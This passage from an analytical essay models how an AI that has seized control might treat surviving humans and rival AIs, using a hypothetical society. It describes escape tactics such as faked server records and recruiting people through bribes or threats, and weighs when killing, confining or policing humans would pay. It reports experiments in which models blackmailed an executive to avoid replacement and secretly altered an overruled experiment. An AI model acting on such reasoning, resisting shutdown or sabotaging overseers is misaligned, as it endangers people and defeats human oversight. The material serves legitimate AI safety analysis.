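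The second argument is that AI systems could take over the research. Each generation of AI might improve its successor's software without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that, if this loop can speed itself up, hardware limits would not affect how quickly AI became extremely powerful. The loop accelerates if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles training efficiency, and existing estimates disagree on whether it does. The Epoch AI essay expresses doubt that this would happen, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in one year. In that case Marn's limit would fail in under ten months.

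### How low the requirement could fall

The requirement cannot keep falling forever, because training a superintelligence always takes some calculation. If the lowest possible requirement is above Marn's limit, the limit works permanently, however clever Marn's researchers become.

The human brain hints at where this floor might be. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the New Carlisle data centre could power about 52 million of them. Over the first 25 years of life, a brain uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours, which New Carlisle uses in 15 seconds. General intelligence can therefore run on a tiny fraction of the energy AI companies now use, and people may be very far from running out of improvements.

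Converting this into FLOP is much less certain, because nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to match a brain. If it needs 10¹⁵ a second, twenty-five years of learning comes to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and if that were the floor, Marn's limit of 10²³ would hold forever. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the floor would be 8 × 10²² and the same limit would fail on the schedule in the table. A tenfold difference in this estimate therefore determines whether the barrier is permanent or might last five years, and the real uncertainty is larger than tenfold.

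The comparison may also be off in either direction. A newborn brain already contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which the 25 years leave out. A superintelligence must also do much more than one person can, which could raise the minimum it needs. But engineers do not have to build with living cells or fit a brain through the birth canal, as evolution did, which could lower it.

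Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, based a well-known forecast on comparisons of this kind. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she estimated how much computation a brain does and how much it would take to train an artificial network of that size, allowed for better algorithms, and then asked when somebody could afford the training. Her original median date for transformative AI was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, that may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated progress in software, and her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. An AI in control that trusted a similar calculation could make the same mistake about Marn.

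On this evidence, premise 1 is probably true for a society that keeps a reasonable share of today's chips. A society that has lost them might need decades to recover. The AI in control could safely ignore that society for a while, but not forever, because there is no known reason why people could not eventually rebuild the chip industry.

### Whether anyone would try

Premise 2, that some people would build a rival, depends on how many people it would take. Suppose that Marn has 5,000 people with the right skills and that 1% of them, or 50, would join a project to build a rival. That is too few for a project that needs 500 specialists, but more than enough for one that needs 20. The computing requirement matters too. If it kept falling sixfold each year for five years, a training run that had needed 24,000 chips for a year would need about three. A few friends could then pay for it, and majority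 opposition would no longer be a safeguard.

The chance of an attempt also grows with time. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that some group makes a serious attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. In a real society, the yearly chance would vary as attitudes and laws changed, and the AI would have to account for the worst periods as well as the average ones.

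Fear of another superintelligence might stop people from trying to build one, but present behaviour suggests that fear alone is not enough. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the AI industry to slow down. At the time, METR was finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

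This is imperfect evidence about survivors. AI companies compete with one another, and each can tell itself that stopping alone would only help the others. They also expect to make money, and the disaster they fear has not happened, whereas Marn's people would have seen it happen. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because the world saw in 1945 what they do to cities. Most countries capable of building them have chosen not to, but nine now have them. Fear, treaties and self-interest restrained the majority, but that would disprove premise 2 only if building a rival required the majority's help.

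Survivors would also have a better reason than fear not to build a rival AI. To win the world back, they would need one that served human interests, and humanity would already have failed to build such an AI at least once, with far more money and talent. The people who understood the subject best would know that another attempt would probably produce another AI with its own goals. This should discourage careful builders, but it would do less to discourage people who thought they knew better or who hated the AI in control enough not to care what replaced it.

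A free society could try to stop such people by banning AI research. As long as building a rival required a data centre, it could enforce the ban by watching a few buildings. Once building one required only a few chips, Marn's own police would have to search homes and workshops, and keep doing so through every change of government.

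## Judging how much a late rival would threaten the AI in control

Premise 3 is that a rival could seriously damage what the AI in control values. This depends heavily on when the rival appears. An AI trained in Marn's data centre a month after the takeover would face an opponent still establishing its control. The same training run a thousand years later might produce a rival that posed almost no threat.

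### Three stages of the AI's rule

Just after the takeover, the AI in control still depends on power stations, chip factories and networks that people built, and probably on some of the people who run them. According to an essay on the blog Cold Takes, AIs plotting a takeover would be vulnerable if people noticed too early, because people could attack or shut down the few areas that house most of the servers. An AI that has just taken control has the same weakness until it spreads out its hardware.

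Other laboratories might also be close behind the one that built the AI in control. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to *From 8B to Frontier*, a study of AI misbehaviour. If a takeover happened with a gap like this, somebody might finish a rival within a year. But if AI had made research a hundred times faster by then, the leader would make as much progress in those eight months as used to take about 67 years.

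In the second stage, consolidation, the AI builds its own factories, robots and power supply, and stops needing people. Most of its hardware is still on Earth and its technology is still improving, so a newcomer might discover something the AI has missed.

At maturity, the AI in control has technology near the limits physics allows and resources far beyond Earth. A newcomer could at best match that technology, and would have to do so with only the matter and energy the AI had left on one planet.

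**Example – Marn's rival at three dates**

Marn trains a rival AI and runs it on Marn's 20,000 chips, which draw about 25 megawatts. The table compares these figures with invented ones for the AI in control. The last column shows how many times the rival would have to double its computing power to catch up if the AI in control added none.

| Stage | Power the AI uses for computing | Advantage over the rival | Doublings to catch up |
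|---|---|---|---|
| Just after takeover | 25 gigawatts, enough for 20 million such chips | 1,000 times | 10 |
| Consolidation | 1 terawatt, under a third of today's world electricity output | 40,000 times | 15 |
| Maturity | A millionth of the sun's output | 15 trillion times | 44 |

The last column shows why a small rival could matter. If it doubled its hardware every month, it would close the largest gap in under four years. But it could do this only if it had room to grow and the AI in control did not interfere. On Earth, it would run out of room. Even a rival that captured all the sunlight reaching the planet, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, would be far weaker than the AI in the last row, which uses more than two thousand times as much power.

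Power is a crude measure of strength because a surprise attack can overcome greater numbers, and most of a mature AI's machines might be too far away to help quickly in a fight on Earth. A rival might therefore do a lot of local damage even if it had no chance of winning.

### Whether a small project can overtake the world

The table assumes that the rival uses its hardware about as well as the AI in control does. A small project with much better ideas might not need equal hardware. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later published the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

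Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, and would quickly approach the limit of its hardware. He compared this to a nuclear reactor that goes slightly past the critical point, where the reaction can run away before anybody has time to respond. He also expected the gains to stay inside one project. AIs with different designs store what they learn in different forms, so an AI would find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to another.

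Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's expectation that AI would develop more like farming or industry, with many people improving many technologies over decades. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly showed the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use his tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without overtaking anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

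Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The gap widens if past wins make it easier to win again, or if the leader can seize a resource and defend it for much less than it is worth. It narrows if competitors can learn about each other's work. Yudkowsky suggested a case that fits the list well, in which one AI takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then guards them against other AIs.

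After a takeover, nearly all of these conditions favour the AI in control. It has already seized the most resources, and it need not publish anything. Today's laggards stay close partly by copying the leaders, but Marn could copy the AI only if the AI allowed it.

One of Hanson's arguments favours the rival. A major new technology makes the outcome of a conflict less predictable, which helps whoever is behind. An AI in control would therefore have reason to worry about people working on any technology that could still change who is ahead, even if they were very unlikely to succeed.

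The debate is still unsettled. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of which of them had predicted better, argued that compute had turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's model implied. If that remains true for stronger AIs, a rival on 20,000 chips would be at a severe disadvantage from the start.

### A dilemma about sudden leaps

Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody can pull far ahead, even if competitors keep their work secret. On a steep one, a leader pulls away if competitors keep their work secret but not if they share it. On one with cliffs, a single discovery can give one competitor the option of taking over the world, however much the others have shared. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs.

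People who agree with him have the best reason to think that a small group in Marn could build something formidable, but also that the AI in control is already far above it. If self-improvement takes an AI close to the limit of its hardware, the rival would be limited by one data centre, while the AI in control would already be near the limit of all the hardware it owns. People who agree with Hanson have less reason to worry about a late rival, since a project cut off from the world economy would improve slowly. Hanson also argued that an AI would need to be about as powerful as all ten billion humans together to take over the world, and that this would be harder in a world that already contained stronger beings. A late rival would face at least one such being, the AI in control.

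Soares's warning about the next superintelligence still holds despite this dilemma if there are cliffs the AI in control has not climbed yet. The rival would have to find one first. Suppose each side's chance of making the discovery is proportional to its computing power. With the figures in the table, Marn's rival would get there first about once in 1,000 tries just after the takeover, once in 40,000 during consolidation and once in 15 trillion at maturity. If there were ten such discoveries to make in the first stage, the rival's chance of making at least one first would be about 1%.

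These odds may be too low, because the AI in control might choose to improve itself slowly. Yudkowsky expected that an AI designed to be safe for people would not change itself until it had verified that the changes would leave its goals intact. An AI in control that wanted to keep its own goals would have a similar reason for caution, and a rival might skip the checks. Skipping them could plausibly help the rival in the first weeks. Later, the rival would have to gain more from skipping checks than the AI in control gained from having tens of thousands of times as much compute. At maturity there would be no important upgrades left to rush.

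So the damage in premise 3 should fall steeply over time. In the earlier example of four ways to treat Marn, the rival did 1,000 units of damage and the AI banned AI research. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI would allow full autonomy once the damage fell below about 20 units. That is a fiftyfold drop, far smaller than the roughly 15-billion-fold drop in the rival's chance of winning a race to a discovery between the first stage and the last. The damage might still never fall below 20 units if the rival could do harm without winning.

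### Harm from a rival that cannot win

The simplest harm a rival could do is sabotage. Just after the takeover, a rival that wrecked a few chip factories could set the AI in control back considerably. Once the AI in control had matured, a rival could still destroy things on Earth, but these would be a tiny share of what that AI owned.

A rival could also escape into space and outrun the AI in control. Suppose that AI had sent out spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light, and the rival launched its own at 99.9% a hundred years later. The rival's craft would take the lead after about 11,000 light-years, well inside our galaxy, and could claim everything beyond that point. A mature AI would launch at the highest speed physics allows, so a latecomer could not overtake it. The danger therefore applies to earlier stages, when the AI might have launched its first spacecraft before perfecting them.

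A rival would have to survive long enough to grow before it could do any of this. Cold Takes describes how a population of AIs no cleverer than people might manage it. They could fake a company's server records to seem to be doing their jobs. They could recruit people with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them buy property and rent servers in their own names. They could then expand this base, perhaps underground, until it was too hard to attack. This plan assumes that the authorities are human. An AI in control would probably expect it, since it may have used the same plan itself. The essay also argues that each side's total numbers and resources decide such a conflict, and these would favour the AI in control.

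A rival would need less strength to threaten the AI in control than to defeat it. For example, the rival could threaten to release a plague in Marn unless the AI gave it a share of its resources. A lenient AI would be vulnerable to this threat because it would care what happened to Marn's people, whereas an indifferent one could ignore it. The lenient AI could commit to never giving in, which would discourage threats, but people would die if a rival carried one out.

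A late rival would be most dangerous if it found allies within the controlling AI's own system. That AI might be a coalition, or it might run billions of copies of itself, some of which had come to want different things. A faction that changed sides would bring its hardware with it, so the rival would no longer face a thousandfold disadvantage.

There is some evidence that current AI agents will secretly work against the organisation that runs them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, managers had overruled an AI research assistant's objection to an experiment. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models, one did so in a single run and ten never did, although many openly blocked or altered the work. Lynch and colleagues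 were deliberately searching for failures, and they warn against using the rates to rank the models.

A superintelligence would presumably check its own parts far better than a company checks its software. If a faction of those parts were ready to revolt, it could do so without Marn's help. A free human society would add to this danger only by giving the faction an ally it could not find elsewhere.

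### Fighting, bargaining or merging

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with goals hostile to people that had just gained a decisive advantage. He expected it to take over the universe, because that would bring it 1,000 units of what it wanted, while sharing technology and trading would bring it 10. By the same reasoning, the AI in control would crush a weak rival as soon as it found one.

If the rival was strong enough to make a war destructive, both sides might prefer a deal. Suppose the AI in control has 100 units of resources, the rival has a 1% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 5 units. The AI in control can expect 94.05 units from fighting and the rival can expect 0.95. Both would do better with any settlement that gives the rival between 0.95 and 5.95 units. A rival with almost no chance of winning could therefore get several times what it would expect from a war, because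 the AI in control would give up resources to avoid the destruction.

The AI in control might still refuse to give the rival 3 units, because the rival could use them to grow and then demand more. The deal would also show everybody else that they could gain by building a rival, and if ten regions each built one, the AI might have to give up 30 units. Yudkowsky mentioned that AIs might make binding agreements by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. This would help prevent the rival from demanding more, if each AI could be sure that the code it was reading was the code the other was running, but it would not discourage other regions from building rivals.

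The two AIs could go further and merge, building a joint successor that pursued both sets of goals, weighted by bargaining strength, perhaps 97 to 3. They would then no longer need to arm against each other. Yudkowsky thought a future with many independent powers would waste enormous resources on defence and deterrence, and he preferred one with a single decision-maker at the top. After a merger, Marn would again face one AI in control, with slightly different goals.

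A war between AIs could be much worse for people than for either AI. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI without competitors loses almost nothing by growing a few days more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, but an AI at war might lose everything by waiting, so it has a reason to strip the planet. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the AI in control would probably defeat a late rival quickly, which weakens his argument for fearing one.

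### How present models react to replacement

Nobody can observe a superintelligence facing a rival. The nearest experiments put a language model in charge of a company's emails and let it discover that another model was about to replace it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies this way. The model could send emails without approval, and it learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers also told the model to serve American interests, and its successor had the opposite aims.

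Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers then removed the goal conflict, and the emails stated that the successor had exactly the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the successor, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Without a threat or a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

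The main criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers openly described how they had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and had closed off the honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to persuade the executive and that the board was out of reach. The models may also have suspected that the scenario wasn't real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested.

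*From 8B to Frontier* repeated the experiments in 2026 on 22 models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt stated that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. One reader suggested that the low rates might be due to models recognising the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly did. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but Lynch's team found other kinds of misbehaviour in the newer models.

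These experiments give very little information about a superintelligence. The models faced an employer's decision and had one crude way to resist it, whereas an AI in control might switch the newcomer off. The drop in Anthropic's models from 96% to zero in about a year suggests that the reaction depends heavily on training. That is little comfort, because any AI that has taken over the world is one whose training failed to make it accept human control.

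The version with identical goals is the most relevant to premise 3. An AI that cared only about its goals should welcome a more capable successor that shared them, if it believed the description. Some models resisted anyway. An AI in control with a similar habit might suppress a rival that posed no danger to anything it valued, however large its own head start was.

### Whose side the rival would be on

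People in Marn would presumably build a rival to win the world back for humans. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that researchers with shallow insight would by default produce an AI that did not share human values, and that its goals would become fixed once it could improve itself reliably. Marn's researchers might have learned from the first failure, but they would be working in secret and have to get it right before the AI in control found them.

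The most likely rival is therefore a third party with goals of its own. It might promise people good treatment while it needed their help, as the AIs in the Cold Takes essay do, and then break the promise.

The rival's strength matters more to the AI in control than its loyalty to humans. If the rival won, the AI in control would lose whether the rival wanted to take the world back for humans or use it for its own purposes. A rival loyal to humans might be easier to make a deal with, since people who wanted to run their own affairs might settle for a small part of the universe.

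A lenient AI would also have to consider what a disloyal rival would do to people. If the rival won, people who had survived the first takeover would face a second, and the new ruler might not be lenient. So the AI in control could have a reason to ban AI research for the sake of Marn's people as well as its own. That reason would last as long as a rival could do serious harm on Earth, possibly long after it had stopped threatening anything else the AI owned.

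## Comparing the costs of killing, confining, policing and tolerating humans

An AI in control that feared a rival could kill people, confine them, police them or accept the risk. According to premises 4 and 5 together, the danger that remains when people keep their autonomy would outweigh the AI's leniency. Evaluating these premises requires a common measure for all four options. Most writers on the subject use the share the AI would give up of all the resources it could ever reach.

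### The price of keeping people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes, thinks sparing people would reduce the AI's resources by well under a billionth, mostly through delay. Protecting people while its industry grew would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can claim fewer of them. Keeping the Earth's environment intact would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter, though probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth.

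Paul Christiano gave similar figures in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow it by closer to a month than a year. The two men's agreement is weak confirmation, because both were guessing and neither showed a calculation.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing the Earth. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the sun and left a gap for the Earth would lose that share. The same share of Bernard Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky gives as $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault won't hand that over just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the solar system is so big that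 even an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, so the comparison is not evidence against an AI sparing the Earth because it wanted to.

The same post gives a much smaller figure for survival alone. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An AI with a very faint concern for people might therefore grow their food under lamps and let the Earth freeze. Confining people can take fewer resources than leaving them free, even when there is no rival AI.

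A commenter on Redwood Research's notes thought that even this would use too many resources. If each person needs 8,000 kilograms of matter to live in minimal comfort, an AI could instead turn that matter into a near-perfect computer. By the commenter's estimate, keeping one person alive for one second would then mean giving up as much calculation as all existing computers could do in 3 billion years. The figure is so large because the imagined computer is so powerful, not because a person needs much matter. Eight billion people at 8,000 kilograms each would use about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

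### When killing would pay

These figures assume that the AI's power is secure. Greenblatt points out that an AI without total dominance would find people at least slightly threatening, so killing most of them might improve its odds of keeping power. Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill people because it had no other reliable way to make sure they were harmless, or to carry out threats it had made. He thinks a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing from killing people.

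An AI that might still lose control could gain a lot by killing people. If killing them raised its chance of keeping control from 98% to 99%, sparing them would mean giving up, on average, 1% of everything it could ever reach. That is ten million times the billionth it would lose by delaying its industry. Greenblatt accepts that a tiny motivation to spare people would probably not protect them here, though it would be enough to protect them from industrial growth. He guesses that if industry did not wipe people out, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

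Commenters disagreed about whether killing people would help an AI. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI. Once it had enough robots to run its industry, it could release a virus, which would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that the leaders of human coups often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and he expects the same to hold for AI. Killing people early could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build up power gradually. Another commenter objected that coup leaders spare people because they want to rule them, and an AI would not need to rule them.

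Greenblatt's side has the stronger argument if the AI can wait. The argument for the virus is stronger if the AI is in a hurry, for example because another laboratory is a few months from finishing a rival. The commenter who proposed the virus also pointed out that a single AI gives up the least by sparing people when it pulls ahead so quickly that they are no danger to it, yet many of those who expect an AI to spare people think such a sudden leap unlikely.

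One critic of Greenblatt's notes doubts that many people would survive a violent takeover, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight. Either they would win before the AI had a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic sees few stable outcomes in which the AI kills billions and leaves the rest alone because they cause it so little trouble. The critic compares this to fatal airliner crashes, which often kill everybody on board and seldom about half. The critic gives superintelligence only an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of humanity.

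If that is right, a free Marn would almost always follow a takeover that killed few people. It would still have its universities, its engineers and, unless the AI confiscated them, most of its chips. Sparing people during the takeover would leave the AI with the survivors best able to build a rival. The objection is less convincing against confinement, because an AI that disarmed people first might hold many survivors at little risk, however much they wanted to fight.

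### The price of policing

Christiano claims that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. He offers this as a reason not to kill people, and does not say how they would live. A civilisation could meet both conditions by locking everybody up, so his claim weakens the case for killing but does not settle premise 4.

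The commenter who proposed several superintelligent police for each person came closer to describing a free society. These police would also help run people's homes and technical infrastructure, and would be copies of the machines that protected the AI's own society everywhere else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that once the AI's advantage is large enough, guarding against any danger from humans takes only a fraction of the resources it has already set aside for them.

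The share of the AI's computing power needed to watch every person depends on how much it has. Suppose a separate AI watches each person and runs on one present-day chip, which draws about a kilowatt. The table takes its invented figures for the AI's computing power at each stage of its rule from the earlier comparison with Marn's rival.

| Stage | Power the AI uses for computing | Share needed to watch Marn | Share needed to watch 8 billion people |
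|---|---|---|---|
| Just after takeover | 25 gigawatts | 40% | 320 times the total |
| Consolidation | 1 terawatt | 1% | 8 times the total |
| Maturity | A millionth of the sun's output | 0.03 billionths | 21 billionths |

Just after the takeover, the AI could not give everybody a personal guard, and a guard for Marn alone would use 40% of its computing power when it was most likely to need that power. To watch everyone, even the mature AI in the last row would use thousands of times more than Christiano's figure of a trillionth of its resources. To get down to that figure, it would need about 2% of the sun's output. With hardware as efficient as a human brain, the watchers would use a fiftieth of the energy.

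An AI without the resources to watch everyone could still watch the chip factories and data centres, because there are far fewer of them. If it could not do that either, it would have to confine or kill people until it had the resources for a better option.

Whether policing humans would keep working is a harder question than how many resources it would take. In a similar exchange, a sceptic questioned whether the police could succeed for the 10³⁶ years that the sceptic estimated the universe could support life. In that time, some untaught genius might work out in his head how to build an AI, tell others and find an unwatched place to run it. The sceptic also doubted that an AI with a trillion times more computing power could treat a smaller one as barely a nuisance. If fighting the smaller one would take even slightly more resources than killing people now, an AI indifferent to humans would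 kill them.

### Adding up cost and risk

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt combines cost and risk in a single calculation. The model below is not theirs, though it uses their figures. An arrangement that leaves people free is acceptable to the AI in control if

c + p × s ≤ v

where:

- c is the cost of policing, as a share of the AI's resources
- p is the residual risk of a rival
- s is the share of its resources that the AI would lose to the rival
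- v is the value the AI puts on human freedom over its next-best option, measured as the largest share of its resources it would give up for it.

If the next-best option is confinement, c and p count only what freedom adds, since confined people also need guards and might also escape.

**Example – three AIs consider freeing Marn**

Each AI can police Marn at a cost of a trillionth (c = 10⁻¹²) and keep the remaining risk to a billionth (p = 10⁻⁹). Christiano gave these as upper limits and expected both to be much lower. A rival would take everything, so s = 1. Marn's freedom then costs 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁹, or 1.001 billionths.

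An AI that values Marn's freedom at a thousandth of its resources easily accepts, because that is about a million times the value needed. One that values it at a billionth narrowly refuses, because that falls short by about 0.1%. One that values it at a trillionth also refuses, because it would be giving up about a thousand times what Marn's freedom is worth to it.

In this example, the risk makes up 99.9% of what the third AI would expect to lose by setting people free. It could therefore keep them alive as uploads, which would take about a trillionth of its resources, while refusing almost any risk from freeing them.

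The AI could also spend more on police. If doubling the spending halves the risk, then p = 10⁻²¹/c, and the total, c + 10⁻²¹/c, is lowest when c is the square root of 10⁻²¹, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Freedom then costs about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, a sixteenth of the earlier figure. The AI at the edge would now accept comfortably, but the third one would still refuse. The halving rule is invented, and policing on that scale might also take away some of the humans' freedom.

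The model supports the argument about lenient AIs more strongly than the earlier example of four ways to treat Marn, where only a narrow range of leniency led to confinement. Suppose an AI cares equally about people's survival and their freedom, and that keeping people alive means giving up a trillionth of what it has, while freeing them means giving up a billionth. The AI keeps people alive but unfree if the most it would give up for either is between those two figures, a thousandfold range. If freeing people carries a residual risk of one in a million, the range is a millionfold. But Greenblatt's ceiling for keeping people alive in their bodies is a billionth. If the true figure were near that ceiling and the risk were no higher than Christiano's limit, the range would almost vanish, and an AI willing to give up enough to keep people alive would nearly always be willing to free them.

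### What a rival could take

In the model, the AIs accept the least residual risk when a rival would take everything. The next table gives the highest residual risk each AI would accept for smaller losses, leaving out the cost of policing.

| What a rival would take | AI that values freedom at a trillionth | At a billionth | At a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
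| A thousandth of everything, on average | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | Any risk |
| Only the Earth's share of the sun's light | 1 in 450 | Any risk | Any risk |

The middle row fits the period just after the takeover, when Marn's rival had about one chance in 1,000 of beating the AI in control to a decisive discovery. The last row describes a mature AI that uses the sun's whole output and can keep a rival from leaving the Earth. Yudkowsky's figure for the Earth's share of sunlight is then the most damage a rival could do, so an AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people could free them even if it were certain they would build a rival.

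Premise 5 is therefore much easier to defend for an AI whose control is new. The premise also requires that the rival have some way to get into space. If a mature AI's guards failed to stop one rival spacecraft in a million, and a craft that got through could take everything, the average loss would be a millionth instead of half a billionth. An AI that valued freedom at a trillionth would then accept only a 1 in a million risk of a rival, instead of 1 in 450.

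The AI has to keep the total residual risk small over the whole period in which a rival could do that much damage. If free people had a 63% chance of trying to build a rival over a thousand years, the AI could miss no more than one attempt in about 630 million to hold the total risk to a billionth.

### How much an AI might care about freedom

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 30% chance that an AI which took over would be willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that it would use at least a trillionth, which leaves about 55% for AIs that would use between a trillionth and a thousandth. The example's limit of about a billionth falls within this range. On these numbers, premise 5 is false for nearly a third of AIs if they care about people's freedom as much as their survival, and uncertain for over half.

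Other readers of the notes are less hopeful. One gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, and only a 1% chance to preferences left over from training. Nobody has a way to test these percentages.

Greenblatt's numbers concern human survival, which an AI might value without valuing human freedom. The same sceptical reader gives the example of an AI that loses 1 unit for each person it kills, gains 1,000 units from a star it uses itself, and gains 10 from a star it gives to humans. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, far more than the solar system is worth to it, so it spares everyone but gives them nothing. These preferences give it no reason to accept a risk for the sake of an elected assembly in Marn.

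Greenblatt thinks an AI might respect the wishes of existing beings, much as he thinks people who came across aliens would not kill them for their planet if the aliens wanted to keep living there. Most people want to run their own affairs, so such an AI would value their freedom as well as their lives. A commenter doubted that people behave this way, arguing that many would demand that somebody stop the aliens by force if they intended to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Premise 5 depends mainly on whether the AI cares about what people want or only about their continued existence, and Greenblatt's percentages do not separate the two.

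The form of the AI's concern matters as well as its strength. Another commenter compared saving the Earth to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI with a slight preference for people might always prefer another galaxy to saving the Earth, since even a billionth of its possible resources is several galaxies. Greenblatt answered that he means a willingness to give up a fixed share of the AI's resources, however rich it becomes. The commenter thinks that kind of concern is natural in humans but unlikely in an AI that developers trained by rewarding results.

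The disagreement changes the model's predictions as the AI expands. Suppose an AI would give up one star for human freedom, but never a galaxy. If a rival could take only the solar system, the possible loss would stay fixed as the AI expanded, so the AI's decision would not change. If the rival could take everything, the possible loss would grow with the AI's territory, so an AI that tolerated a free Marn when it owned ten stars might refuse to when it owned a billion.

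Greenblatt suggests that the AI might also gain from treating people well, because aliens it met later might want humans alive and have something to trade for them. But one reader pointed out that some buyers might prefer people preserved in perfect stasis to people who had developed for millions of years in poor conditions, which would give the AI a reason to keep Marn unfree.

A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argued that the balance behind permanent disempowerment is very fragile, because people would die out if they were slightly less valuable to the AI and would get a real share of power if they were slightly more valuable. The thousandfold range in the model suggests the balance is less fragile than that, but the range is still small compared with the uncertainty about how much an AI would care, which spans at least nine orders of magnitude.

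### Knowing that a risk is one in a billion

The difference between a billionth and a trillionth matters only to an AI that can tell them apart, and experience alone would not be enough for that. An AI that watched n societies like Marn and saw no rival could be 95% confident only that the risk for each society was below about 3/n. To be that confident that the risk was below one in a billion, it would have to watch about 3 billion societies without seeing a rival.

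The AI would therefore have to calculate the risk, and its calculation might be wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has overlooked something important, and that the real risk in that case is 1%. The total risk is then at least 10⁻⁸, ten times Christiano's limit, however small the calculated risk was.

Aircraft designers already have to estimate risks too small to measure by testing. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen only about once in a billion flight hours, so engineers calculate the odds by combining the failure rates of separate parts. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to one kind of fault faster than they did, and its 737 MAX crashed twice within five months.

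A superintelligence would have better methods. It could have copies of itself play Marn's cleverest rebels and count how often they escaped, running the test far more often than any aircraft maker could. The copies might still share its blind spots, and a test cannot include a method of building AI that nobody has thought of. The critic who doubted that a violent takeover would leave many survivors adds that present AI systems often defy people because their reasoning has gone wrong. An AI in control with the same fault might never carefully compare the costs.

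Killing everybody would not reduce the risk to zero either. The AI might miss a hidden group, or a computer that somebody had left running with instructions to continue. The model compares the risk of killing people with the risk of freeing them, so an error that affected both equally would cancel out. But only living people can find new ways around the AI's defences, so most errors would probably make freedom look safer than it was.

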